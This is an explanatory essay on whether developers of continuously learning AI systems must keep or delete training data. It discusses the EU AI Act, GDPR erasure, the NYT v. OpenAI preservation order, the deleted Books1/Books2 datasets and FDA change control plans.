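The logs mainly concern a system's operation. They must help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, so they might have to show that an update took place. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, also connects Article 12 with tracing a problem back to the training data. That is good practice, but the article never mentions training data. Lawmakers could have written a specific rule for it, as they did for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. According to AI Act Explorer's *Article 12*, those systems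 must be able to record the input that led to a match.

The data governance rules probably cover live training, because the Act defines training data as any data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. But a provider could check a batch for quality and bias and then delete it. The Act also requires procedures for data retention, but only for work done before a system goes on the market, so the wording doesn't cover a batch that arrives a year later.

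A provider has to keep its technical documentation up to date, so the documents would have to mention a live data stream. The ten-year retention period starts at the system's release and doesn't restart with each update, so a provider that updates the system in its ninth year may have to keep the documents for only one more year.

The rule on feedback loops deals most directly with learning after release. Suppose a hiring model ranks applicants, the employer interviews only those near the top, and the model is then trained on the new hires' job performance. It gets no data on how the other applicants would have performed, so an early bias against some group can persist. To detect such a bias, the provider would need at least a count of low-ranked applicants by group.

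A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a learning system can avoid repeated assessments by describing the changes in advance. For example, the provider might state that the hiring model will retrain every week and that its error rates for men and women will stay within 2 percentage points of each other. Once the week's data are gone, test results can still show whether the model stayed within that limit, but not why it exceeded it.

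High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether thousands of small weight updates count as a change in design. If they don't, a company could release a hiring model in November 2027 and let it learn from applicants for years without being subject to these rules.

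Developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish the public summary since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments kept this requirement. The European Commission's template includes a question about whether the developer trained on data from users of its own services. If training continues on new data, the developer should update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. A model updated every five hours would change about 876 times in six months, and the summary could cover all of those changes in a single paragraph.

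Regulators may demand access to the training data of a high-risk system, but the Act sets no minimum period for keeping those data. The 2026 amendments partly fill this gap. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order these companies to keep any data it considers necessary for checking compliance, and can fine them if they disobey, but an order cannot recover data already deleted.

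A provider must also investigate serious incidents, such as a death. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the system updates every five hours, the provider would have to pause the system's learning or at least save the checkpoint.

It may be unclear who has these duties when customers change a model by using it. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer whose model does not discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. Under the AI Act, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. If ordinary use counted as substantial modification, the agent would become responsible for the records but would probably have neither the skill nor the access to keep them.

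### What the GDPR requires developers to delete

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, and the AI Act does not override it. A company may keep such information in identifiable form only for as long as its stated purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit. A developer could keep conversations for safety investigations if it said so beforehand and could justify the period, but not merely because the data might be useful someday.

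People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example because they have withdrawn consent or the company no longer needs the data. The company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if European or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

Hashes of personal data often count as personal data. In 2014, the EU's privacy regulators classed hashing as pseudonymisation, which replaces an identity with a code but does not make the data anonymous. The Spanish regulator and the European Data Protection Supervisor added in 2019 that a company has to assess how easily someone could recover the original data from a hash.

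In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for an organisation that can link the codes to names, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. It had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultants Deloitte. By the court's reasoning, a list of keyed hashes might be personal data for the operator with the key and anonymous for an auditor without it. A plain hash of a phone number would be much harder to defend as anonymous, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

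Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights hold statistical relationships between fragments of words. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, a developer has to show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The board's view has more authority, and the reconstruction attacks on gradients and weight changes support its caution.

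If an operator keeps old checkpoints in place of its training data and the weights count as personal data, storage limits apply to the whole archive. A person whose address the model has memorised could then have a claim concerning every checkpoint saved since the model learned it.

### Erasing data that nobody can find

An operator that has already deleted a person's records and every backup has no raw data left to erase, but it can show the person its deletion log. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a textbook on AI and personal data, recommends recording what the operator deleted, when, and who authorised it.

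The operator may instead hold a sample with names and account numbers removed. Under the GDPR, it does not have to keep those identifiers just to answer requests. If it can show that it cannot tell which records belong to someone, the right to erasure does not apply to those records unless the person supplies information that identifies them. For example, a user could send a copy of an old message, and the operator could search the sample for it or compare its hash with the stored hashes.

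Personal data is harder to remove from the weights. According to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, the European Data Protection Board expects developers to consider ways of removing or suppressing personal data in a trained model, despite the technical difficulties. The most reliable way is to retrain the model without the person's records, but an operator can't do that once it has deleted the rest of the training data. It can still use details the person supplies to test whether the model repeats them, then either train the model not to or block such answers with a filter. A filter leaves the weights unchanged and requires the operator to store the person's name.

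In 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, the company said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of training on the newspaper's articles without permission. The Times and other news organisations also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used the chatbot to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats, according to a news article reposted by aggregoctt.

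In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that OpenAI called the order an overreach that put its users' privacy at risk. The judge refused to reconsider. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* explains that she thought it too early to weigh the burden against the benefit without knowing whether the remaining chats were representative. A few users tried to intervene, but the court turned them down because they were not parties to the lawsuit.

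It was reasonable to worry that the remaining chats might not be representative. Suppose that users delete 10% of their chats, and that copied articles appear in 5% of the deleted chats but only 1% of the others. The true rate is 1.4%, so someone who examined only the remaining chats would underestimate it by more than a quarter.

In August, the judge approved an agreement for OpenAI to sample certain chats marked for deletion, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). The two sides would then discuss what the sample meant for the order. In October, they agreed to end the general duty to preserve new chats, effective 26 September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep future outputs from certain accounts, as well as the data it had already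 saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

The case then turned to chats that OpenAI had kept anyway. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The following March, she ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

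The order overrode users' deletion choices for about four and a half months, which shows that a court can stop a company from keeping its promise to delete data. But OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, so the order probably came too late to save most of the chats that users had deleted during the first 16 months of the lawsuit. The logs also held ChatGPT's answers, not a record of what any model had trained on. An investigator who wanted the data behind an update would need a differently worded order, issued before the retention window closed.

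### The deleted book datasets

The other dispute concerns Books1 and Books2, two collections that OpenAI listed in 2020 as training data for GPT-3. They contained books from LibGen, a pirate library. LegalReader reports that OpenAI deleted them in 2022, a year before it faced any copyright lawsuit, and that OpenAI says it has never deleted any other training datasets.

OpenAI first told the authors suing it that it had deleted the books because it no longer used them. When they asked for more detail, it said its reasons were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Those reasons could greatly affect the damages. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* notes that damages can rise from $750 to $150,000 per work if a company infringed copyright wilfully, or from $750,000 to $150 million for 1,000 books.

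Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, which she thought were likely to be relevant to wilfulness. She found that OpenAI had given up its privilege by changing its position. But she found that the authors suing OpenAI had not shown that the messages served a crime or fraud, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) explains.

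OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January 2026 he said of the company's changing account, "it's not a good look". But he reversed the order in February. MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that OpenAI had not disclosed any privileged material, so it had not waived privilege.

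Deleting the books made it harder to establish what the data contained and left outsiders arguing about OpenAI's motive, though its own paper and internal messages still showed that it had used the books. A company that deletes every dataset on a published schedule can easily explain any one deletion. If a company deletes only two datasets, people will reasonably ask why, and after Judge Stein's ruling they may never learn the answer. A developer can reduce this problem by recording its business reason when it deletes the data, separately from its lawyers' advice.

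Keeping the books would also have been risky, since a judge in a separate case faulted Anthropic for storing pirated books permanently in a central library. American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company loses electronic records after that point, a federal court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable, but only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

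### Planned changes to medical devices

Under American medical device law, a regulator can approve a changing model without approving each version. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

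The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make and says whether each will apply to all devices or only to some, such as those in one hospital. It then sets out a protocol for collecting and storing data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

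Suppose a program detects tumours in lung scans. The plan might allow retraining on scans from new machines, provided the updated program still finds at least 90% of tumours in a test set never used for training. If an update finds only 88%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan and must record the failure. The test set must be large enough to detect such a drop. With 200 tumours, the typical error is about 2 percentage points, so a result of 88% could easily be due to chance.

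The manufacturer uses its quality system to document each change, including the test results and the approval. The quality rules in force since February 2026 require it to keep these records for at least the device's lifetime, and for no less than two years after release. The protocol has to explain how the manufacturer will store and retain its training data, but the guidance doesn't set a period for keeping every scan. A manufacturer could therefore propose to delete its training scans and keep the test set, and the FDA could decide whether that was acceptable for the device.

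This system suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee and measure. A plan for a general-purpose chatbot would have to cover an enormous range of behaviour.

### The case for deletion

Privacy advocates point out that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Once a company stores these conversations, thieves can steal them, courts can order their release, and later managers can find new uses for them. Access rules reduce these risks only while everyone with access follows them, but nobody can leak a record that no longer exists. Advocates can cite the ChatGPT order, which kept users' deleted chats in storage because of a lawsuit between other parties. The court would not hear the users' objections.

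Advocates also distrust safety and quality as reasons for keeping data, because those reasons can justify keeping almost anything. In 2023, the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely. Amazon, which had said it kept them partly to improve speech recognition, agreed to pay $25 million to settle. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual users' models could raise similar privacy concerns. People who expect someone to read their conversations later may also stop asking about the subjects they most need help with.

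### The case for retention

The people a model harms are often not the people whose data trained it. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never have used the hiring system. Others, such as the children in LAION-5B's images, are in the training data but never agreed to be included. Both groups may need the training data to show what went wrong. If developers may delete it whenever they like, they can control how much evidence is available for claims against them.

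Faults can also go unnoticed for a long time, as with LAION-5B and ChatGPT's goblins. Supporters of retention can add that deletion protects users from one kind of harm but exposes them to another, since a model that learned something dangerous from users' conversations will keep answering those users.

The privacy argument for deletion is strongest when a company would keep raw conversations for years without a specific purpose. Retention is easiest to justify for high-risk systems and in the weeks just after an update, when investigators are most likely to need the data and the company has had little time to lose them.

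### Windows, access and legal holds

A short retention window with restricted access partly addresses both concerns. An operator could keep the full stream for 30 days, allow only a few named investigators to read it, and record every search. After that, it could keep a small sample for longer, perhaps in a sealed archive that several parties must agree to open.

A legal hold suspends the deletion of data that a serious incident or lawsuit has made relevant. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* advises operators to check for such holds before they delete anything. The hold can be narrow if the operator has logged its updates well. If a model is updated every five hours and investigators trace a fault to one checkpoint, they need to freeze only the data behind that update, which is 1/144 of a 30-day window. Without the log, they would probably have to freeze the whole month.

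A hold should also have an end date and cover as few people as possible. The ChatGPT order originally had no end date, and later agreements narrowed it through sampling, a list of accounts and an exemption for European data. A judge or regulator could require these limits from the start and let someone represent the affected users.

International services will still face conflicts. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure when European or national law obliges it to keep the data, but an American court order is not such a law. The company could try to rely on the exception for legal claims, but it would have to show that it needed each European user's data for the case. To make this easier, it can record the region of each batch and store European data separately, so that an American hold does not automatically stop the deletion of European data.
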